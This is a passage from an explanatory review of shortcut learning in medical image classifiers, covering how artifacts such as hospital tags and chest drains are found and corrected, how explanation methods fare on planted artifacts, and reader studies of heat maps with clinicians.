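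Because the researchers created these correlations, the table shows which cues a network will use when those cues predict the label perfectly, but not how often such correlations occur in hospital data. The researchers also couldn't test many properties fairly because the records had too many missing values or too few patients in one of the groups being compared.

Developers can introduce a shortcut themselves while preparing the images, as the upside-down scans illustrate. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* examined a routine step in which software deletes the skull from brain scans. This step steered networks towards features such as brain volume, a shortcut that hospital records could not have revealed. Brain volume is medically relevant because brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, but developers who hoped the network would find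 subtle changes in the tissue would be mistaken about what it had learned.

### Comparing the routes to discovery

| Route | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at another hospital | Pneumonia and hospital identity (Zech and colleagues) | Shortcuts that work at both hospitals |
| Reading errors and splitting results | Chest drains (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | Rare subgroups and cues people can't see |
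| Explanations | COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) and pacemakers (Sourget and colleagues) | Cues spread over the image, or a wrong feature in the right place |
| Hiding the diseased region | Effusion without lungs (Sourget and colleagues) | Artifacts that lie over the diseased region |
| Comparing images with and without an artifact | Skin markings (Winkler and colleagues) | Artifacts that nobody suspects |
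| Checking records | Magnetic field strength (Won and colleagues) | Anything the hospital did not record |

External tests and masking can reveal that something is wrong, but they rarely identify the artifact. Explanations are most useful at that point because they suggest what to investigate. Looking at ordinary X-rays can also identify the artifact, which is how Zech and colleagues learned about the reversed colours and Oakden-Rayner's team learned about the drains.

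A network's internal signals may contain a patient's sex without affecting the diagnosis, so finding a cue there does not show that the network uses it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests for such use in chest X-rays and skin images by checking whether a network's fairness changes with how strongly it encodes an attribute such as sex. If fairness stays the same, the attribute is probably not a shortcut behind the unequal results.

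In all of these cases, researchers discovered the shortcut, usually by comparing many images. No clinician discovered one from a single patient's explanation during routine work. Comparing images helps because a highlighted pacemaker on one X-ray may look like a one-off, while the same highlight on a hundred X-rays shows that the network relies on pacemakers as a rule.

### Correcting a network after a find

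The most direct correction is to remove or edit the affected images and retrain the network. Pahde and colleagues point out that this requires the full training set, can be expensive and may discard useful information. Developers can avoid some of this work by checking the data before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that screens large collections and selects images for people to review.

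Developers who know the artifact can also train the network to disregard it. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, did this for the direction of the X-ray beam, which can indicate how ill patients are because those who can't stand are usually X-rayed from the front. They trained a network to detect pneumonia while making the beam's direction as hard as possible to recover from the network's internal signals. It performed better at outside hospitals than a standard network.

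Reveal2Revise, the framework that Pahde and colleagues extend, covers the whole process from discovery to retesting:

1. Reveal. Software compares explanations or internal signals across many images and picks out unusual groups. Clinicians and developers look at each group and decide whether it reflects an artifact or a valid but rare sign of disease.
2. Model the artifact. From a few images with the artifact and others without it, software fits a direction in the network's internal signals, as TCAV does. It scores every other image by how far its signals point that way. People inspect the images with the highest scores, correct the labels, and repeat the process.
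3. Revise. Developers either retrain the network briefly with a penalty for using that direction, or remove the corresponding signal whenever the network runs.
4. Re-evaluate. They test the network on clean images and on images to which they have added the artifact regardless of diagnosis. A network that still relies on it will do worse on the second set.

The score in step 2 is a simple sum:

artifact score = Σ_i h_i · a_i(x)

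Here a_i(x) is the strength of internal signal i for image x, and h_i is that signal's weight in the artifact's direction. Among skin images labeled free of rulers and chest X-rays labeled free of pacemakers, the highest-scoring images did contain the artifact, which earlier annotators had missed.

The first two steps therefore use clinicians' labels, and someone with medical knowledge must also decide which features the network should unlearn. This is a better use of clinicians' time than checking explanations patient by patient, because one decision about a group of images affects everyone the network later assesses.

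The reveal step can fail. Rulers appear in different places, and the software could not find them by grouping ordinary heat maps, but it could by grouping internal signals. A change in brightness was hard to recognize among the network's internal features but easy to find by grouping explanations. Pahde and colleagues also warn that a dominant artifact may not look unusual. This limitation matters because an artifact present in most images of a disease can do the most damage.

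Corrections only partly worked on artifacts that the researchers added themselves. One method removes the artifact's signal only from images that seem to contain the artifact. With it, a network for endoscopy images was right on 97% of clean images and 92% of images with a false timestamp. For skin lesions, accuracy still fell from 87% to 60% when a black circle surrounded the lesion. A cruder version that removed the signal from every image cut accuracy on clean endoscopy images to 83%, probably because it also suppressed valid features.

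### Separating the disease from the artifact

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark from 2026, compared methods that keep information about the disease apart from information about the confounder. The network divides its internal signals into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and training penalizes any statistical dependence between them:

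loss = classification error + λ · dependence(z₁, z₂)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one task, the network had to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays, and the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The researchers then reversed this correlation in the test images. In another task, the network had to detect drusen on cross-sectional scans of the retina, and the confounder was a faint artificial filter.

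| Training method | Effusion, AUC after reversal | Drusen, AUC after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Penalty based on distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing and the same penalty | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Rebalancing means showing the network rare combinations more often, such as effusion in the sex that seldom has it in the training set. For effusion, it achieved nearly all of the improvement without an explanation or a new design. However, it removed less of the information about sex than the scores suggest. A simple classifier could still recover the patient's sex from the disease part of the signals with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% when the researchers added the penalty and 50% by guessing.

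The drusen task also shows that an ordinary test can give no sign of the fault. The standard network already had an AUC of 0.99 on the original test images, which had no filter.

All these methods need a label for the confounder on each training image, so they can correct only shortcuts that someone has already identified.

### Correcting with counterfactual images

Bender, Delzer and colleagues tried to avoid that requirement in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). Their method generates counterfactual images, and a "teacher" judges whether the real sign of the class has changed in each one. If only something irrelevant has changed, the method adds the image to the training set with its original label, so the network learns from an example in which the artifact and the correct answer no longer go together.

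The researchers measured accuracy separately for each class with and without the confounder, then averaged the four results so that rare combinations counted as much as common ones. In one task, finding cancer in tissue images, the confounder was the hospital's scanner and stains, and the average rose from 55.3% to 78.7%. A rival method that penalizes the artifact's direction reached 81.3%, but the researchers gave it perfect labels for the confounder.

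The second medical dataset came from toxicology tests on rat ovaries. The network had to distinguish two stages of follicle, the structure that contains an egg cell, by the layers of cells around the egg. It had learned to use size instead, because follicles usually grow as they mature. Correction raised the average from 65.9% to 83.9%, the highest of any method in the comparison.

These results don't yet show that clinicians could do the teaching. In most experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the artificial correlation. People gave feedback only in a test with simple pictures of squares, where it improved the network. Random feedback reduced the network's accuracy to chance, so the method depends heavily on good judgments. A pathologist would have to judge many altered images, which may look strange.

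### How common shortcuts are in products on the market

Case reports can prove that shortcuts occur, but not how often. Researchers publish a case because they found something, and nobody knows how many networks passed similar checks that were never published. A company that discovers a shortcut in its own product can correct it without telling anyone.

Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues reviewed 173 papers and analyzed in detail 37 on detecting or correcting the Clever Hans effect. Most imaging studies don't test for shortcuts, so the lack of a reported shortcut is weak evidence that a network doesn't use one.

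The known cases are not fully independent, because several use the same few public image collections. Most of the networks were research models, and researchers deliberately trained some of them on skewed data. A company may have cleaner images from many hospitals, or private data with artifacts that no outsider has seen.

Measuring how often marketed products rely on artifacts would require researchers to run the same tests on a representative sample of products and publish the clean results as well as the failures. Independent researchers could do much of this without access to a product's parameters. They only need to run the product on their own images to see whether covering a lung or adding a pen mark changes the output.

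## Tests of explanation methods on planted artifacts

Nobody can check whether the heat map of an ordinary X-ray is correct, because what the network used is unknown. A radiologist can outline the pneumonia, but the outline is not the correct explanation if the network relied on something else. For this reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the correct explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" for real images.

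To test an explanation method, researchers can plant an artifact by adding a tag to the training images of one diagnosis, then train a network on them. They confirm that the network relies on the tag by adding it to new images and checking that the diagnosis changes. A faithful explanation of those images has to highlight the tag. Researchers also need a clean network, trained without the tag, for which explanations should not highlight the tag even when it is present. A method that highlights the tag for both networks does so whether or not the network relies on it.

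The main alternative is a deletion test, in which software erases the regions that a heat map ranks highest and records how fast the network's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran such tests on a network for breast MRI scans and found that the results depended on how they erased the regions. When they painted the regions black, the best method scored 0.346 (lower is better) and a random order of deletion 0.355, so the heat maps seemed almost worthless. When they removed the regions from the network's calculation, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. Black squares look nothing like an MRI scan, so they probably disrupt the network wherever they are.

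### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

Before testing whether a method can find a tag, researchers can check whether its heat maps depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Replacing every layer erases everything the network learned, so a heat map that still looks the same afterward cannot have shown what the network learned.

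Guided Backpropagation failed this test. It traces the calculation backwards from the output to the pixels and discards negative signals, which produces crisp outlines. These outlines hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the outlines by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Grad-CAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which shows how fast the score for a class changes with each pixel.

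The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any network or training data. A hospital tag has sharp edges, so the methods that produced them could highlight a tag whether or not the network used it.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the network could only memorize which picture had which label. It matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network could recognize digits.

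Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. After randomization, the positive and negative signs in its map, which mark evidence for and against a class, no longer matched the original, but the outline of the object remained. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the difference.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the parameter randomization test with eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. A method passed if randomizing the network's parameters changed the saliency map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. Five of the eight methods failed on a network for detecting collapsed lungs, and two failed on a network for detecting pneumonia.

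| Method | Photographs and digits, 2018 | Collapsed lung, 2020 | Pneumonia, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, is the most worrying of the eight methods. It agreed best with the marked areas of disease, so clinicians might well have preferred it, but its maps for a network with random parameters were too similar to its maps for the trained network.

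The contradictory results for Guided Backpropagation suggest that the test's result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reached that conclusion using pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails on one task may therefore still be useful on another. Passing also proves little, because a heat map can change with the network and still leave out the tag.

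### Known and unknown artifacts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a planted artifact to someone who doesn't know it is there. They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognizing dog breeds. The artifacts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

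They measured each network's dependence on an artifact with a spurious score:

spurious score = P(network predicts class j once the artifact is added | it did not predict j before)

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older children makes the network classify 90 of them as prepubertal, the score is 0.90. The researchers treated a network as relying on an artifact if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts.

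They tested three classes of explanation. The first was heat maps, made with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. The second was TCAV, the concept-based method. The third was influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each affected the network's result for a new image.

For the heat maps, they calculated three measures:

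- Detection compares the shortcut network's heat map of an image containing the artifact with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. High similarity is good.
- Cause for concern compares the heat maps of the shortcut network and the clean network for an image without the artifact. If they are very similar, the user gets no warning.
- False alarm compares the two networks' heat maps for an image with the artifact. If they are very similar, the method makes the clean network look as if it relied on the artifact. A variant compares the clean network's map directly with the ideal map.

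All three use an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
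| Cause for concern (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it to some extent when the network didn't. Guided Backpropagation, which was best at detection, was also the worst in this respect. None of the four reliably showed that the network depended on the blurred background.

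TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it gave few false alarms. It detected the blur poorly even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores for the shortcut network and the clean network were similar, so the scores did not reveal the artifact.

When the network relied on the artifact, influence functions ranked more training images containing it near the top. But a user has to know about the artifact to see why this matters. Someone who only checks whether the top images belong to the right class could end up trusting the faulty network more.

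According to Adebayo and colleagues, none of the methods could conclusively detect an unknown artifact. The cause-for-concern measure only weakly supports this conclusion for the heat maps. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own standard, so the maps of the two networks differed. That difference may not have been a useful warning, though, because separately trained networks often produce different maps. Arun and colleagues trained the same network design twice on the same X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the SmoothGrad maps of the two copies had a similarity of 0.18. A hospital also has no clean copy of a network to compare with.

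The logical argument for this conclusion is stronger. Even a perfectly faithful heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the tester has to open an image that contains one. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays have the tag and a tester opens 20 heat maps at random, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 X-rays has it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc methods may be effective at detecting unknown artifacts. It proposes a way to score all kinds of explanation on this ability.

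### What users did with the explanations

The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed network's predictions, with one of three kinds of explanation or none, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using the network. One group knew that the network might rely on a spurious artifact, and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings.

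| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty network, though SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw influence functions gave every network a 3, so those explanations didn't help them tell good networks from bad ones. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rated the faulty network below the midpoint.

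### Three artifacts in chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues, whose pasted tags raised the AUC for enlarged hearts, used the same networks to test six explanation methods. They had placed the tag in the lower left corner of the image. In separate experiments, they added bright vertical lines, which foreign material in an X-ray machine can cause, or a slanted edge that hid part of the bottom of the image, as in many real CheXpert images. For all three artifacts, they varied how many training images with an enlarged heart contained the artifact.

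The researchers used five of the methods to explain a standard ResNet-50: Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which makes counterfactual images. The sixth was Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable model that some of them had developed. For each test, the researchers used up to 100 images whose diagnosis changed when they added or removed the artifact. This test is stricter than one that only checks a network's average behaviour, because the diagnosis depended on the artifact in every image they scored.

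Their first metric is confounder sensitivity:

confounder sensitivity = artifact pixels in the top 10% of the heat map / all artifact pixels

If a tag covers 500 pixels and 450 of them are among the 10% most strongly highlighted pixels in the image, the sensitivity is 0.9. A random heat map would score about 0.1. The metric doesn't penalize highlights elsewhere, since the network may also use the heart. It does put large artifacts at a disadvantage, because one that covered 20% of the image could never score above 0.5.

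The second metric is the correlation between the explanations of the same image with and without the artifact. If the artifact reverses the diagnosis, the explanation should change too, so the correlation should be low. A good method should therefore show high sensitivity and low correlation for networks that rely on the artifact, and low sensitivity and high correlation for a network trained without artifacts.

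SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to this ideal. SHAP detected the tag more easily than the vertical lines, while Attri-Net was more consistent across the three artifacts and was the only method that highlighted the lines recognizably. Guided Backpropagation was about as sensitive to the artifact whether or not the network used it, so a user could not infer from a highlighted tag that the network relied on it.

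Sun and colleagues concluded that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding reliance on artifacts, and recommended SHAP for checking an existing black-box network. Their results for the two methods are not fully comparable, because SHAP explained a ResNet-50 while Attri-Net explained its own predictions, and the two models may have used the X-rays differently. On images with an artifact, SHAP tended to highlight only the artifact, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart.

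### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Part of the difference comes from the choice of methods. All four heat-map methods in the 2022 study use gradients, and Sun's team also found that gradient-based methods did poorly. The 2022 study didn't test SHAP or Attri-Net, the two methods that succeeded in Sun's study. Both studies found that Guided Backpropagation, the only method they share, highlights tags the network doesn't use.

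The artifacts also differed in visibility. A tag, bright lines and a hidden corner are all easy to see, and Sun's team tested nothing as faint as a blurred background. The gradient methods in the 2022 study also did fairly well at detection when the artifact was the visible tag.

The biggest difference is that Sun's team knew where the artifact was. They calculated sensitivity by counting the highlighted pixels there, and every image they scored with this metric contained the artifact. The metric corresponds to the 2022 study's detection measure, which assumes a known artifact, not to its test for unknown ones. A clinician would have to notice the highlight without help and realize that it has nothing to do with the disease, which is harder for bright lines across the chest than for a tag in the corner.

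The two studies' findings are compatible. Some methods can show that a network relies on a visible artifact if the user looks at an affected image and recognizes the artifact as irrelevant. Neither study found a method that reliably reveals an artifact to someone who does not know what to look for.

### Concept tests can accuse a clean network

Later work has been less favourable to concept-based methods than the 2022 study, which found few false alarms. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added the image of a microscope lens to photographs of skin lesions. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma photographs with the lens from 0 to 90%. They then tested the network trained without the lens on sets of images in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma.

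The lens should have zero importance for this network. But a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover a concept from the network's internal signals, assigned it up to 12% of the total importance of all the concepts. This figure rose with the correlation in the test images. Concept directions like those TCAV uses also gave false alarms. In a similar test with a timestamp that appeared in no training set, their score varied between 0.5% and 11% depending on the set of images.

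A good melanoma network has strong internal signals for melanoma. If most melanomas in the test images also have a lens, those signals predict the lens too, and a probe for the lens picks them up instead. A hospital that audits a network with its own images could easily confuse the two, because the artifacts worth worrying about usually appear with the disease.

ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, calculates how much of the variation in a layer's signals each concept explains after accounting for the diagnosis and the other concepts. The lens explained less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers of the clean network and 43% in the output of the most heavily contaminated one. ICON still requires someone to list the concepts and label the images for each, but it also reports the variation that no listed concept explains. A large remainder may mean that an artifact is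 missing from the list.

Comparing heat maps across a whole dataset can reveal shortcuts that people can't see in any single image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* uses three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a suspected attribute such as the patient's sex. Software ranks image regions by their importance to each network, then compares the first two networks' rankings with the third's. If the tested network's ranking is a closer match than the balanced network's, the tested network may be using sex as a shortcut. In tests on chest X-rays and brain scans, the match grew closer as the researchers strengthened the correlation between sex and diagnosis. The method needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it too depends on someone suspecting the shortcut first.

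### Vision transformers and foundation models

Many newer diagnostic networks are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them using components called attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight. These weights are easy to display as a heat map, but a patch can receive a large weight without affecting the diagnosis.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head that concentrated on text in the corner of the film in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Painting over the text with realistic tissue shifted some of the attention to the lungs. When they switched off the same head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays, only 5% of the predictions changed. Predictions changed no more often for images where the head had focused on text (4.9%) than for the others (5.2%). Switching off two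 more heads raised these rates to 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively.

They conclude that the text still influences the diagnosis through other parts of the network, and that tests of the output cannot reveal this. Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that the text receives attention but has little effect on the diagnosis. The head already attended to text in a transformer trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned a link between text and lung disease. When they painted over the text, they measured the change in attention but not in the diagnosis. Researchers could test the two explanations by planting a tag and comparing a network that relies on it with one that doesn't.

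Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid attention weights. A transformer can process an image with a patch missing, so they remove each of the 196 patches in turn, without filling the gap, and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. One of their two measures is a ratio:

index = largest fall from a patch outside the object / largest fall from a patch inside it

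An index value above 1 suggests that the network relies on something other than the object. Someone has to draw a box around the object first. The index would miss an artifact inside the box, such as a chest drain across a collapsed lung, and could flag real signs of disease outside it. Most of the experiments used everyday photographs, but a case study examined invasive breast masses.

Foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images and then adapt to many tasks, also use shortcuts. When *RoentMod* added a lung mass to normal chest X-rays, the foundation model Ark+ also raised its predictions for every other finding tested. Both foundation models in the experiment tended to report fluid in the lungs regardless of which disease was added. The experiment didn't test explanation methods. Poolpol and colleagues studied a breast MRI network that uses the foundation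 model DINOv3, but they planted no artifact, so their ranking of heat maps doesn't show which would expose a shortcut.

Written explanations are harder to test in this way. When a vision-language model's answer changed to match its edited reasoning in *Position, Not Provenance*, the content of the reasoning may have determined the answer, or the model may just follow any text that looks authoritative.

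### Training a network to produce better heat maps

Developers sometimes penalize a network during training when its heat maps highlight anything outside the relevant object. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, checked whether this changes what the network uses or only how the heat map looks. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three artifacts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that correlated with the label, or a tint over the whole picture.

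Penalizing or realigning the heat maps increased the share of highlighting on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But these methods improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points on test pictures where the researchers had broken the link between artifact and label. Training on pictures with the background removed raised it by up to 4.8 points, although this helped less with the colour tint, which also covers the clothing.

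The same kind of training could move a diagnostic network's highlights from a hospital tag to the lungs while leaving most of its reliance on the tag in place. Clinicians would then be less likely to notice the shortcut.

### How planted artifacts differ from real ones

Most planted artifacts are easy cases because researchers usually add one at a time, with a clear outline and a strong link to a single diagnosis. Real artifacts can lie on top of the disease. Pahde and colleagues add that a network may confuse them with valid signs, for example when its signals for suspicious colours in a skin lesion also respond to normal differences in skin tone.

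Researchers also tend to choose networks that rely strongly on the artifact, and images where it has a large effect. Suppose a tag raises the predicted probability of disease from 0.55 to 0.65. The diagnosis is the same with and without the tag, so Sun's team would have excluded the image, and a network that always behaved this way would fall far short of the 2022 study's threshold of 0.85. A shift of that size could still change the diagnosis of many borderline patients, and a method that detects strong reliance on an artifact may miss moderate reliance like this.

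The breast MRI data from Won and colleagues would make a harder and more realistic test, because both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer relied on magnetic field strength, which people can't see in a scan. An explanation method that could reveal this reliance would be useful for artifacts that clinicians can't spot themselves.

Few of these tests involve users, and none of the main ones involved clinicians. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that the field relies heavily on computed scores and that user studies are less common. These scores could underestimate how well radiologists would detect artifacts, because radiologists know what a normal film looks like and might question a highlight in an odd place. They could also overestimate it, because they are calculated from every highlighted pixel, while a busy radiologist may only glance at the heat map.

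## Experiments on whether explanations raise trust and accuracy

Most studies that show explanations to clinicians are small. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* covers 51 such studies from a search that ended in November 2025. They had 861 participants in total, with a median of 10 per study. The reviewers rated 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians. They describe all 861 participants as clinicians, but the 118 people in the largest study had no medical expertise.

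Where researchers used a dedicated measure, they mostly reported good results, except on safety:

| Outcome | Studies measuring it | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the output | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations improve safety here if they keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Both studies that found a benefit also changed how clinicians received the advice. In one, clinicians saw evidence for and against the diagnosis.

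The results for trust are weaker than they look. The reviewers counted a rise in either trust or confidence as positive. In 20 of the 51 studies, clinicians rated explanations without any formal comparison, so high ratings for a heat map do not show that trust would have been lower without it. In 21 studies, researchers collected only opinions or expert checks and did not measure whether the explanations changed decisions.

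### Separating the explanation from the prediction

The results for diagnostic decisions have a different problem. The reviewers accepted two kinds of baseline, a network without explanations or no network at all. Suppose radiologists are right on 80% of images alone and on 88% with a network that also displays a heat map. All eight points may come from the prediction. To isolate the explanation, researchers need a third condition in which clinicians see only the prediction:

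effect of the explanation = accuracy with prediction and explanation − accuracy with prediction alone

One of the 23 positive results the reviewers cite is a rise in neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% with a network and heat maps. But the same neurosurgeons had already reached 87.7% with the network's prediction alone, so the heat maps account for at most 0.8 of the six percentage points.

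In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read the same CT images twice, first without Grad-CAM heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster the second time. Both improvements could have come from seeing the scans again rather than from the heat maps.

### Accuracy with and without the explanation

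In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, and 29 finished all 25 MRI scans. For each scan, participants first decided alone whether a brain tumour was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. They then saw the network's prediction and could revise their answer, and finally saw a SmoothGrad heat map and could revise it again. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it was the most faithful to this network.

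The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). If the heat map had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 35% of the time, and researchers usually require that probability to be below 5%.

The network was right on 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%, so a neurosurgeon who copied every prediction would have almost matched the group's score with both kinds of help. Jin and colleagues found that participants improved mainly because their decisions converged on the network's. To do better than the network, they would have had to recognize its three errors, but the heat maps gave no explicit reasons or clinical features to help them. In two of the published examples, participants rated their agreement with the heat map at 3.1 out of 10 for a correct prediction and 4.1 for a wrong one.

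SmoothGrad is a post hoc method, and a more faithful explanation might help more. Djoumessi and colleagues tested this with the sparse BagNet, which marks the patches that contribute most to its score for diabetic retinopathy. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, judged 60 retinal photographs in each condition. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the network was right on 75% of them. The ophthalmologists' accuracy was 61.1% without help, 75.8% when they saw the network's prediction, and 78.6% when they also saw the marked patches.

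The marked patches seemed most useful for mild disease, where accuracy was 48.3% unaided, 61.7% with the prediction alone and 73.3% with the patches added. Only the last figure differed significantly from unaided reading. The paper concludes that explanations were most effective for difficult decisions, but the gain from adding the patches to the prediction was not significant (p = 0.13). The clearest benefit was speed. The ophthalmologists took 15.9 seconds per image with the prediction alone and 11.7 seconds with the patches, probably because the patches showed them where to look.

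An explanation can also use the clinicians' own vocabulary. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and to diagnose melanoma when it found at least two. The explanation listed the features in words and outlined them on the image. In a study of 116 clinicians, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the network's diagnosis and 73.2% when the explanation was added. The gain from adding the explanation was again not significant.

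In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the network's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation. The researchers suggest that this study found a gain when the earlier one had not because the network was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, and they saw only the explanation to which the network assigned the highest confidence.

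This gain is less than half an image per dermatologist, because each of the 16 images counts for 6.25 percentage points. The dermatologists also saw the same images in both phases, always with the explanations in the second phase. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the evidence they cite comes from radiology. In the subgroup of 25 tracked with the dedicated device, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant.

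In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured reliance and trust as well as accuracy. They asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age, the age of a pregnancy, from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart. In the third stage, they saw heat maps and parts of training images that the network rated as similar. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of models that produce this kind of explanation, describes the study as the only reader study of such explanations with clinicians.

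The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the network's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues published imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the explanation, from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. With ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit from the explanation.

| Study | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too | Significant gain from the explanation? |
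|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | No (p = 0.35) |
| Djoumessi and colleagues, 6 ophthalmologists | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% | No (confidence intervals overlap) |
| Chanda and colleagues 2024, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | No (p = 0.34) |
| Chanda and colleagues 2025, 76 dermatologists | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes (p = 0.013) |
| Nicolson and colleagues, 10 clinicians, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | No (p = 0.6) |

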